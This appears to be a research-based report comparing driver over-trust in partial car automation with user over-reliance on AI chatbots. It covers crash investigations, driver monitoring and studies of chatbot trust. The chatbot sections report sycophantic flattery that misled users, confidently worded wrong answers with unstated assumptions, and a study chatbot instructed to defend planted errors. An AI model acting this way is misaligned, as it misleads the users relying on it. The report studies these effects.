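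Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it improved the graphics and messages before the 2021 launch, that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after one drive, and that it has seen no sign of confusion among customers since. Nold's (2023) slides for Ford list simulator and on-road clinics on mode confusion as part of the development work. Still, in the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 46% of Ford owners thought their system was not designed for extended hands-free driving. Some may have been right about their own car, because the hands-free mode needs a paid subscription or a trial. Tesla owners made a more dangerous mistake, as 45% thought the system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although their cars require hands on the wheel.

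Mode confusion does not explain the San Antonio crash, which shows that a driver can respond correctly to a change of mode and still stop supervising. During the trip, BlueCruise switched twice from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert. According to the NTSB, the driver put force on the wheel within two seconds both times. Minutes later, in hands-free mode, he was glancing repeatedly at the navigation screen when the car hit a stopped vehicle.

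His quick reactions don't prove that he understood the modes, since he could have obeyed the alert without knowing why it appeared. In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) question how well studies measure mode awareness, as researchers often infer what drivers understand from how drivers behave. Drivers also make the opposite error of thinking the automation is off when it is on. Novakazi et al. (2025) report that researchers have widely observed mode confusion in cars with several levels of automation.

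### Whether a chatbot looked the answer up

Chatbots have modes too, although their makers seldom call them that. Many can either search the web before answering or rely only on what the model learned in training. When a chatbot searches, it usually shows a notice and adds links to the answer. Users can therefore often tell the two modes apart, but only if they know that an answer without links usually means the chatbot did not search.

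Many people probably don't understand how a chatbot produces its answers. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a Searchlight Institute survey that asked Americans what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Only 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script.

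The survey measured a general belief about AI, not whether people can tell if a chatbot searched for a particular answer. Some of the 45% may also have had web search in mind, in which case they were partly right. The belief could still do harm, because someone who asks for a tax appeal deadline and thinks the chatbot looked it up in a database has less reason to suspect that the date is invented. Whether people with this belief follow more wrong answers is untested.

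### Which model replied

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a "router" to send each request to one of several models, some stronger and more expensive than others. Many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder reported that users could also see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button.

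In September 2025 OpenAI began testing another kind of switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might temporarily move to a different model when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics that the other model was better suited to handle. It chose separately for each message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only if users asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying customers were angry about losing the model they had chosen.

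These complaints come from people who noticed the switch, so they are weak evidence of how many others missed it. This coverage included no survey of what ordinary users believed. ChatGPT's display may also have changed since.

Automatic switching is the chatbot example most like the Bangalore case. A user who mentions a bereavement as background may unintentionally change which model replies. Whether this leads to worse decisions is unknown. Models from the same company can differ greatly in how often they guess, so a user who has learned to trust a strong model might place the same trust in a weaker one's answer. But OpenAI's safety switch moves people to a model designed to take extra care, and a user who never notices the switch may come to no harm.

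### What a chatbot remembers

Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. ChatGPT has let users view and delete saved memories in its settings, but people who don't know the feature exists won't look there. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked.

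Some interviewees believed the chatbot's memory lasted only as long as a single conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, where other people might be able to access them. A third group, often people with more technical experience, more accurately described the system as summarising conversations or picking out points to keep. Many admitted they didn't know. One was unsure whether a memory feature existed, and even an AI researcher had never used it.

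The interviewees were aged 19 to 27, and most were students or graduates in technical fields, so the general public may understand memory less well. Some may have been describing older or different chatbots, and could have been right about those. Eighteen interviews also can't show how common each belief is.

Zhang and colleagues report that people who think memory ends with the conversation start a new chat to "reset" a chatbot that has become stuck on a bad instruction. If the chatbot has stored something relevant, the reset may be incomplete. Similarly, someone who opens a new chat to get a second opinion might take it for independent advice even though the chatbot still has their earlier view stored. This second example is conjecture, as the interviews did not cover it.

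### Documents and actions

A user who uploads a 90-page lease usually sees the file's name attached to the message. This shows that the upload worked, but not necessarily how much of the text reached the model. Some systems give the model all of a short document but only selected passages from a long one. If the answer is "the lease has no break clause", the user needs to know whether the model had every page or just the passages a search picked out. Many people probably assume it had the whole file, but this is conjecture, as research on it appears to be lacking.

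There is slightly more evidence about actions. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) asked people to try Google's or OpenAI's chatbot with outside travel services and to draw where their information went. Everyone who tested ChatGPT pictured it as an agent that takes the user's details to Expedia and comes back with results. One person who used Google's chatbot imagined that the hotel service would receive their name, contact details and credit card number.

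These drawings show that people readily imagine a chatbot going off and doing things for them. They do not show whether people can tell a completed booking from a description of one. Suppose a user asks for a reminder on Friday and the chatbot replies, "I'll remind you." If it can't send reminders, the user won't get one. A chatbot that can act may show a list of steps, ask for approval or link to a confirmation, but a user who has never seen these may not notice that they are missing. How often people make this mistake is also untested. The mistake would closely resemble what Sarter and Woods saw in the simulator, where pilots entered a target and wrongly assumed that the aircraft would act on it.

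### Who is in control and what stands behind the answer

In a car, the mode determines the driver's job. Once Autosteer is off, the driver must steer, and a driver who does not realize it is off has a second or two to find out. In the worst case, the system leaves a task to the driver while the driver relies on the system to do it, so neither does it.

Most chatbot modes do not change the user's job in this way. The user still has to decide whether to believe the answer, and usually has time to ask where it came from. But a user who is confused about how the chatbot produced the answer may misjudge how likely it is to be wrong. For example, a user who wrongly thinks the chatbot looked the answer up may underestimate the chance of error and skip a worthwhile check. This is closer to over-trust than to the confusion of a driver whose car has stopped steering.

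Actions are the exception, because a person who wrongly believes a chatbot has cancelled an insurance policy or sent a form will not do it themselves. The task then goes undone, just as nobody steers when a driver wrongly believes the car is steering. The analogy with cars should therefore become stronger as people hand more errands to chatbots, although they will usually have days rather than seconds to discover the mistake.

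Sarter and Woods suggested giving pilots a "history" display of what they had told the automation and what it had done. A chatbot could do this easily, because the conversation stays on the screen and each answer could include a line stating which model wrote it, whether it searched, which pages it received and what other actions it took. But such a line may not be enough, since many of the car owners Mueller and colleagues surveyed could find the steering icon and still misunderstood the steering. An experiment could show people answers produced with and without a search, include the line on only some of them, and record which wrong answers people follow.

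## How names, marketing and manner of speaking raise expectations

Car owners may form some of their mistaken beliefs about their systems before their first drive, when they have only a name and some advertising to go on. Chatbot makers advertise too, but their users also form expectations from how the chatbot writes to them.

### What drivers infer from a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested how much drivers infer from a system's name alone. In a 2018 telephone survey, 2,005 drivers each answered questions about two systems chosen at random from five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus. They were told only the systems' names.

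*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) describes a survey that put each system name to about 800 people. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with no more than 33% for any other name. "Autopilot" also had the highest percentage for every other behavior in the survey, including texting and reading a book. Six per cent, or roughly 50 drivers, thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

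The names were assigned at random, so differences between drivers are unlikely to explain the gap. But Autopilot was already famous in 2018, and some people may have been reacting to what they knew about Tesla rather than to the name. The survey also shows that a name can understate what a system does. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, yet at least two-thirds of the people asked about it did not say that letting go of the wheel would be safe.

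When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, it wrote that the name suggests drivers are not in control and may invite them to trust the automation too much. The agency cited no survey to support this reading. It noted that other makers generally prefer words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". Terms used beyond Tesla can also confuse drivers. In *Drivers’ Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 common terms by how much of the driving each one leaves to the human, and several ratings did not match the technical definitions.

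The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment that also measured behavior. Researchers trained 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car to use a Cadillac with Super Cruise. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from materials that emphasized its abilities and convenience, and half as "DriveAssist", from materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions included all the important safety information, and neither contained anything false. Everyone then drove about 31 miles of highway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

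People in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, despite an explicit warning in their materials that it would not. On the highway, they spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. When the system disengaged unexpectedly, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond. Many of the differences in belief lasted through the drive, and some grew. The experiment shows that people can receive an accurate warning and still believe the opposite, but it can't show how much the name contributed, because the name and the emphasis changed together.

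### What regular users believe

For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 604 regular users of three systems in 2021. They found that Autopilot users were not the most relaxed about supervising, which suggests that names are not the main influence.

| Share of regular users who | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
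|---|---|---|---|
| Were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Texted at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 19% | 44% |
| Texted at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Thought texting was safe with the system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| Thought attention reminders were extremely helpful | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Thought lockouts were extremely helpful | 45% | 43% | 43% |

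Super Cruise users were the most likely to treat their cars as self-driving, even though Teoh's respondents had expected less from a system with that name than from one called "Autopilot". The hands-free design may explain this, since drivers who are allowed to let go of the wheel could easily conclude that they can also look away. Few ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable looking away, even though that system has "pilot" in its name. It requires hands on the wheel and keeps helping while the driver steers.

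The cars' owners also differed, with a quarter of the Autopilot users under 35, compared with 4% of the Super Cruise users. Mueller and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of drivers from those of design with their data. Most of the people who were comfortable not watching were thinking of free-flowing highways, but about half of the Autopilot users among them also named major roads with traffic lights.

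Most users approved of the safeguards, but they did not always comply with them. About a fifth of those who had received an attention reminder found it at least somewhat annoying. Of the Autopilot users who had been doing something else when a reminder came, 36% said reminders made them do such things less often, and 19% said more often. The figures for Super Cruise users were 7% and 10%. A few drivers had fooled the monitoring system, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel.

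Lockouts were less popular with people who had experienced one. Of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users whose systems had shut off and would not restart, 54% were at least somewhat annoyed. Some of these users had probably misunderstood the question, because they described the system switching off for ordinary reasons such as bad weather.

About half of each group said they felt extremely safe knowing that the car would alert an inattentive driver. That feeling might encourage people to look away, but the survey did not test this.

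### California's case against Tesla's terms

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV relied partly on a 2022 state law against names that would lead a reasonable person to think a car drives itself, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla’s Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

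Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations*, 2023). The following year, its lawyers pointed to the many notices telling drivers to supervise, and said that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

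An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025, sided with the DMV, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The judge described Tesla's naming as part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a milder penalty in December. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

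Tesla complied and kept both licences. By 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. In its complaint, Tesla says the name Autopilot is "not actually unambiguously false or counterfactual", according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*. Tesla also argues that the DMV produced no evidence that Californians were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing the warnings, as Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports. The suit still appears to be pending. In October 2026 a federal appeals court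 ruled for Tesla in a separate case, but only on whether customers could sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

The AAA Foundation experiment weakens Tesla's argument about warnings, because its participants also had accurate warnings and many still misunderstood the car. Tesla's argument about confusion is harder to dismiss, because although many owners wrongly think they may drive hands-free, nobody has shown that the name is the reason. Super Cruise users had equally dangerous beliefs, and no regulator has objected to that name. A better name is therefore worth having, but it may not do much for owners who believe from daily experience that the car can manage alone.

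### Claims of expertise

Names such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give little indication of what a chatbot can do. Companies make bigger claims at product launches. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. At the time, OpenAI warned users below the ChatGPT message box that it can make mistakes, and told them in its terms of use not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. The two messages are compatible, since experts make mistakes too, but people consult experts so that they don't have to check the answers themselves.

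US regulators have acted against at least one claim of this kind. DoNotPay, a subscription service that helped people with legal disputes, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The FTC's final order, issued in 2025, forbids the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. A company with good test results could still make the claim, and more companies will have such results as models improve.

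It is uncertain how much such descriptions affect users. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people read about language models or recommendation systems in either humanlike or plain terms, and the wording made little difference to their views of AI. The study did not test advertising, but it gives some reason to doubt that descriptions shape expectations of AI as strongly as the name "Autopilot" seems to shape expectations of a car.

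### Confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when an AI sounds sure of itself. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind that verdict. In some versions, the researchers removed an important step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one.

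Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone. If two-thirds of readers would report an error when the tone was neutral, about 55% would when it was confident. Confident wording had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system.

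A survey of trust would therefore have missed the effect, which was that readers scrutinised the reasoning less. The experiment doesn't show that confident wording makes people follow more wrong advice, because agreement did not rise and moral verdicts can't be checked as firmly as a sum or a filing deadline.

### Humanlike manner

Chatbots often call themselves "I". *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted humanlike behaviors in conversations with GPT-4o and found far more first-person pronouns than other signs of personhood. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which the use of "I" raised trust, but only in some contexts.

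The largest experiment on humanlike design found no general effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, varied its response speed, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

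People rated the humanlike version as more human, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but not as significantly more intelligent or competent. Trust rose in some groups but not in others, whether the researchers measured it with a questionnaire or a game played for real money. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that a design that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another. The conversations were short and avoided sensitive topics, and nobody had to decide whether to follow wrong advice. A friendly manner might matter more when someone has talked to an assistant for months about a sensitive topic, such as a divorce.

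### Flattery

Chatbots often tell users that they are right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy affects stated trust more clearly than a humanlike manner does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model had more confidence in its ability and integrity.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices who used a chatbot while solving technical problems. Some who used a highly sycophantic version over-relied on it and did not notice that its agreement had misled them. One remarked that it "just said my thoughts are right". Another participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had correctly named a problem that the participant did not believe in, which the study classes as under-reliance. These observations come from a small group and don't show how often flattery leads people to follow wrong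 advice.

Flattery also removes one of the main benefits of asking for advice. Suppose a user gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, and a chatbot gets 10 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only three questions, and the chatbot will object to most of the user's other 27 mistakes. A chatbot that always agrees will object to none of them, and the user will become more confident in all 30 wrong answers.

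*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found some users complaining online that ChatGPT's praise had become meaningless because it would endorse anything, but only about 1.3% of the discussions studied raised this loss of trust.

### A tone that comes with every answer

A car's name influences a driver's expectations mostly before the first drive. After that, the driver can learn from how the car behaves, whatever its maker calls it. A chatbot's manner of speaking, however, is present in every answer. A user who catches a mistake will get the next answer in the same assured tone, which suggests competence again and works against what the user learned from the mistake.

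An assistant's tone, unlike its name, can also warn the user about a particular answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 34% of an AI's wrong contributions instead of 59% when researchers added expressions of doubt only to those contributions. Expressions of doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty, which also appeared on some correct contributions, had no significant effect.

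By default, models give such warnings too rarely for users to rely on them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed those errors. Hedges were still somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time.

Models were no more open about their assumptions. Some questions lacked a detail needed to answer them, and when models answered anyway, they were wrong about half the time. They mentioned the missing detail or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 such answers. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give, without saying where they live, could get a confident answer that is correct in another country.

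## How attention monitoring works and what it misses

A warning in an AI assistant's answer or a car owner's manual helps only people who are paying attention, so carmakers also try to detect when a driver has stopped supervising the car. A **driver monitoring system** uses sensors and software to track steering force, gaze or head position and infer whether the driver is attentive.

Sensors can't measure attention directly, so the system looks for a sign that usually accompanies it, such as a hand on the wheel. When the sign disappears, a timer starts, and if the timer runs out, the car issues an attention reminder. The timer resets when the sign returns. A driver can therefore be inattentive for a long time without a reminder if the sign is a poor indicator of attention, the timer is long or the reset is too easy.

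### Force on the steering wheel

The simplest systems check for a hand on the wheel. A sensor measures the slight resistance a hand adds to the wheel's movements, according to *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK Department for Transport (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023). The software has to average the signal over time to avoid mistaking a light grip for no grip, so the first warning comes late.

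UN Regulation 79, which covers steering assistance in Britain, allows 15 seconds without a hand on the wheel before a visual warning and another 15 before an audible one. The assistance switches off 30 seconds after that. A car at 70 mph covers more than a mile in those 60 seconds. Carsten and colleagues report delays of up to 70 seconds before a warning in Tesla and Hyundai cars in the US.

On most of these systems, a driver can dismiss every warning by nudging the wheel occasionally, even while reading a text message. The sensor can also fail to detect a hand resting lightly on the wheel, as may have happened in Culver City.

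Touch sensors in the steering wheel rim are better at detecting hands. One manufacturer says its version detects them in less than half a second and can distinguish a full grasp from a fingertip touch. But these sensors can't show where the driver is looking, however accurately they detect hands.

### A camera facing the driver

Newer systems use a camera, usually behind the steering wheel. Software estimates where the driver is looking from their eyes, or from their head position if it cannot find the eyes. It then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell. In the Ford cars that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024, the system counted only gaze toward the windshield as attentive, according to the NTSB.

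If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the Ford displays a visual alert and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the visual alert. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. The five-second timer resets as soon as the camera detects a look at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds.

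In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away from the road for 4.8 seconds and glance back for 0.2 seconds without ever getting an alert, even though they would spend 96% of the trip looking away.

Shorter timers have a drawback too. A supplier of these cameras told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found a two-second limit annoying. The researchers favour three seconds and say carmakers were pressing European regulators for a longer limit.

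Sunglasses, bright sunlight and the steering wheel can all interfere with the camera's view. Ford's camera system detects distraction but is not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate drowsiness detector, but it analyses how the driver steers, so it is no use while the car is steering itself.

### AAA's comparison on the road

*Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), from the American motoring organisation AAA, compares the two methods. AAA tested two cars with infrared cameras, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, and two that relied on the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. The Tesla had a cabin camera but did not use it to monitor the driver.

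Four researchers took turns driving each car at 63 mph on a California toll road, by day and by night. They followed a lead car while a colleague in the passenger seat watched for danger. For ten minutes at a time, the driver took both hands off the wheel and looked down, with their head either up or turned towards the center console. When an alert came, the driver looked at the road for about five seconds and then started again.

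The cars with cameras issued alerts after an average of 5 to 8 seconds, about 50 seconds sooner than the other two. The Tesla consistently took 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai took from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. Darkness made no notable difference.

AAA also reports that the share of time drivers were engaged was about five times as high in the cars with cameras, but this figure depends on the design of the test. If a driver looks up for five seconds after every alert, and the alert comes after eight seconds of looking away, the driver is engaged for 5 seconds in every 13, or 38% of the time. If the alert comes after 58 seconds, the share is 5 in 63, or 8%. The fivefold difference therefore reflects how often the cars issued alerts, not how attentive ordinary owners would be.

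The researchers then tried to avoid alerts without gadgets, by moving their eyes, heads or hands from time to time. They averaged more than five minutes between alerts in the cars without cameras and more than two minutes in the cars with them. In three of the four cars, they went longer between alerts at night. The night drives came after the day drives, so AAA attributes the difference to practice, which owners have months to get.

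In an earlier test, AAA found that Level 2 cars had some kind of problem about every eight miles. If problems occur at random, a driver who looks away for a minute at 63 mph has about a one in eight chance of missing the start of one. Looking away for only eight seconds lowers the chance to about one in 60. Many of these problems would be minor, and all four cars are now several years old, but a shorter timer reduces the risk for drivers who respond to it.

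### Five seconds in San Antonio

The San Antonio crash shows what a camera can miss even when it tracks gaze correctly. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

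The car's monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds. The distances in this table follow from the car's speed.

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the look began |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 548 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 394 feet |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 351 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 131 feet |
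| Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

Over five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for a total of four, but each glance at the road reset the timer. Each look away lasted less than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for the design of in-car screens and other devices. Throughout the five seconds, the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence and gave no alert.

By the first of these glances, he was probably too close to stop, though he could still have slowed down or changed lanes. The NTSB concludes that none of the three glances was long enough for him to recognise the danger. It cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed obvious hazards 57% of the time. A stopped car on a nearly empty interstate at night is similarly rare.

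An attentive driver would have had far longer. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

The Ford had also issued alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The Honda was already in view at the second alert, about 880 feet ahead. The driver must have been looking at the screen again within three seconds of that alert, because he was looking at it when the recording began, five seconds before impact. He later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this, since he did keep looking up.

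### A stricter timer

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, sets tougher conditions for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver after a single look away of more than three seconds. It must also detect when shorter looks away total ten seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets that total.

The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit. The estimate adds the four seconds in the table to the two long looks that set off the alerts, each lasting at least five and possibly eight seconds. The table's three glances at the road would not have reset Euro NCAP's count, since the longest lasted 0.4 seconds.

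However, the estimate is probably too high for the last 30 seconds alone. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the look away that triggered it happened before that period. Counting only the time within the 30 seconds leaves 10 to 13 seconds, plus any looks away that the car did not record. That total still just reaches the limit.

Euro NCAP's count runs continuously, though, and could have reached its ten-second limit earlier. By the second alert, the two long looks away from the road alone totaled 10 to 16 seconds within a 30-second period. The rule would then have required a warning at about the moment Ford's alert sounded, unless the driver had looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, which would have restarted the count. The data do not show whether he did.

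The three-second rule would more certainly have made a difference, because both alerts would have come at least two seconds sooner, and the car covered about 220 feet in two seconds. An earlier alert still might not have kept his eyes on the road, since he had just received two and gone back to the screen. How reminders affect drivers over time is a separate question from how well a car detects distraction.

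Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new vehicles to have systems that warn distracted drivers. The United States has no equivalent standard. When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings in March, it called for national performance standards and asked Ford to improve its monitoring. Its detailed recommendations include warning drivers about repeated short glances and distinguishing between looking at the road and looking at an object in front of it.

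### Eyes on the road

The second of those recommendations came from the Philadelphia crash, which happened a week after the one in San Antonio. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary vehicles, and both of their drivers died. For the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the Ford's driver was looking through the windshield. But an image from the same camera two seconds before impact shows her holding what was probably a phone.

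Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car. When he looked at a phone in front of him, the system recorded him as looking at the road. A driver-facing camera can estimate gaze direction but may not capture an object that blocks the driver's view of the road.

Better monitoring might not have prevented this crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. She was also driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, which left her roughly five seconds to see the stopped cars instead of nearly eight.

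Gaze can mislead even when nothing blocks the view. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) found that some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. The NTSB cites the study as showing that drivers may detect a hazard but expect the car to deal with it.

A driver can look at a stopped truck without noticing it, which crash researchers call "looked but failed to see". A driver can also notice the truck without realising that they have to brake. This is over-trust, and measuring eye direction can't reveal it, because the driver is looking where they should.

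Mental distraction can make a driver look more attentive. According to Carsten and colleagues, people who are thinking hard about something else, or whose minds are wandering, move their eyes less and stare straight ahead. A simple gaze monitor would count a driver absorbed in a hands-free call as watching the road. Carmakers told European regulators that their technology could not detect this kind of distraction, and the review found no system on the market that could do so in real time.

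Gaze is therefore much better evidence of inattention than of attention. A driver who has looked at a screen for five seconds has stopped supervising the car, but a driver can look at the road for five seconds without supervising it. A camera pointed at a chatbot user would have the same limit.

### What a chatbot could observe

A chatbot maker could look for signs of checking without a camera, because its website or app could record whether a user opens a source, how long an answer stays on the screen and what the user types next. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers track clicks on sources and follow-up questions. They note that someone who relies heavily on a chatbot and rarely verifies its answers may be over-relying on it even when the usual measures look fine. For example, a user who accepts 20 right answers without checking has made no mistakes yet, but would probably have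 accepted a wrong one too.

| What the chatbot could record | What it might indicate | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a cited source | The user is checking the answer | They may not read it, or may check somewhere else |
| Time spent on the answer | Careful reading | They may have left the room |
| Edits to the text | Independent judgement | They may fix the style and leave a wrong fact |
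| Follow-up questions | Doubt | The chatbot may repeat or defend its mistake |
| Length of the session | Tiredness or growing dependence | They may simply have a long task |

Makers of AI assistants can already prompt users to take a break after a long session, but session length is only weak evidence of how carefully someone reads.

A long look away from the road is always a lapse in a Level 2 car, but skipping a check on a chatbot's answer is often sensible. Software could not tell from clicks alone when skipping a check is a mistake, because a user could click the same way after asking about a recipe or a drug dose.

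### Predicting over-reliance from clicks

The most detailed attempt to find signs of over-reliance in people's actions is *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The 77 participants, recruited from two universities and with an average age of 22, did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

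The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and told it to defend them if challenged. For those two tasks, they measured over-reliance by the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's own work. For the ranking task, they measured it by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

Meanwhile, a browser extension recorded what participants did. Software grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for groups that went with high or low over-reliance. They found five patterns:

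- When planning the trip, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- People who began by reading the task itself, before turning to the chatbot, tended to have low over-reliance.
- In the ranking task, people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
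- When summarising, people with low over-reliance made small edits in particular places, while those with high over-reliance scrolled quickly and pasted long passages.
- Some people with high over-reliance paused before asking the chatbot anything, as if unsure, but then accepted its answer.

Follow-up questions are an imperfect measure of whether users check an answer. Liu and colleagues report that some participants doubted an answer, asked about it and then adopted it anyway. The study may exaggerate the problem, because its chatbot was instructed to stand by its errors and ordinary chatbots are not.

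The patterns are far from reliable enough to warn of over-reliance. Of the 154 groups of activity the software found, only 54 held up in the researchers' tests on data it had not been trained on, and only 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. The researchers also gave each stretch of activity the person's score for the whole task, so the method cannot identify when someone accepted a particular error.

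Part of the link with copying also comes from the measure itself, because someone who pastes the chatbot's whole itinerary will include more of its 20 errors than someone who takes a few lines, even if neither checks anything. The time limits and the instruction to use the chatbot probably encouraged copying too.

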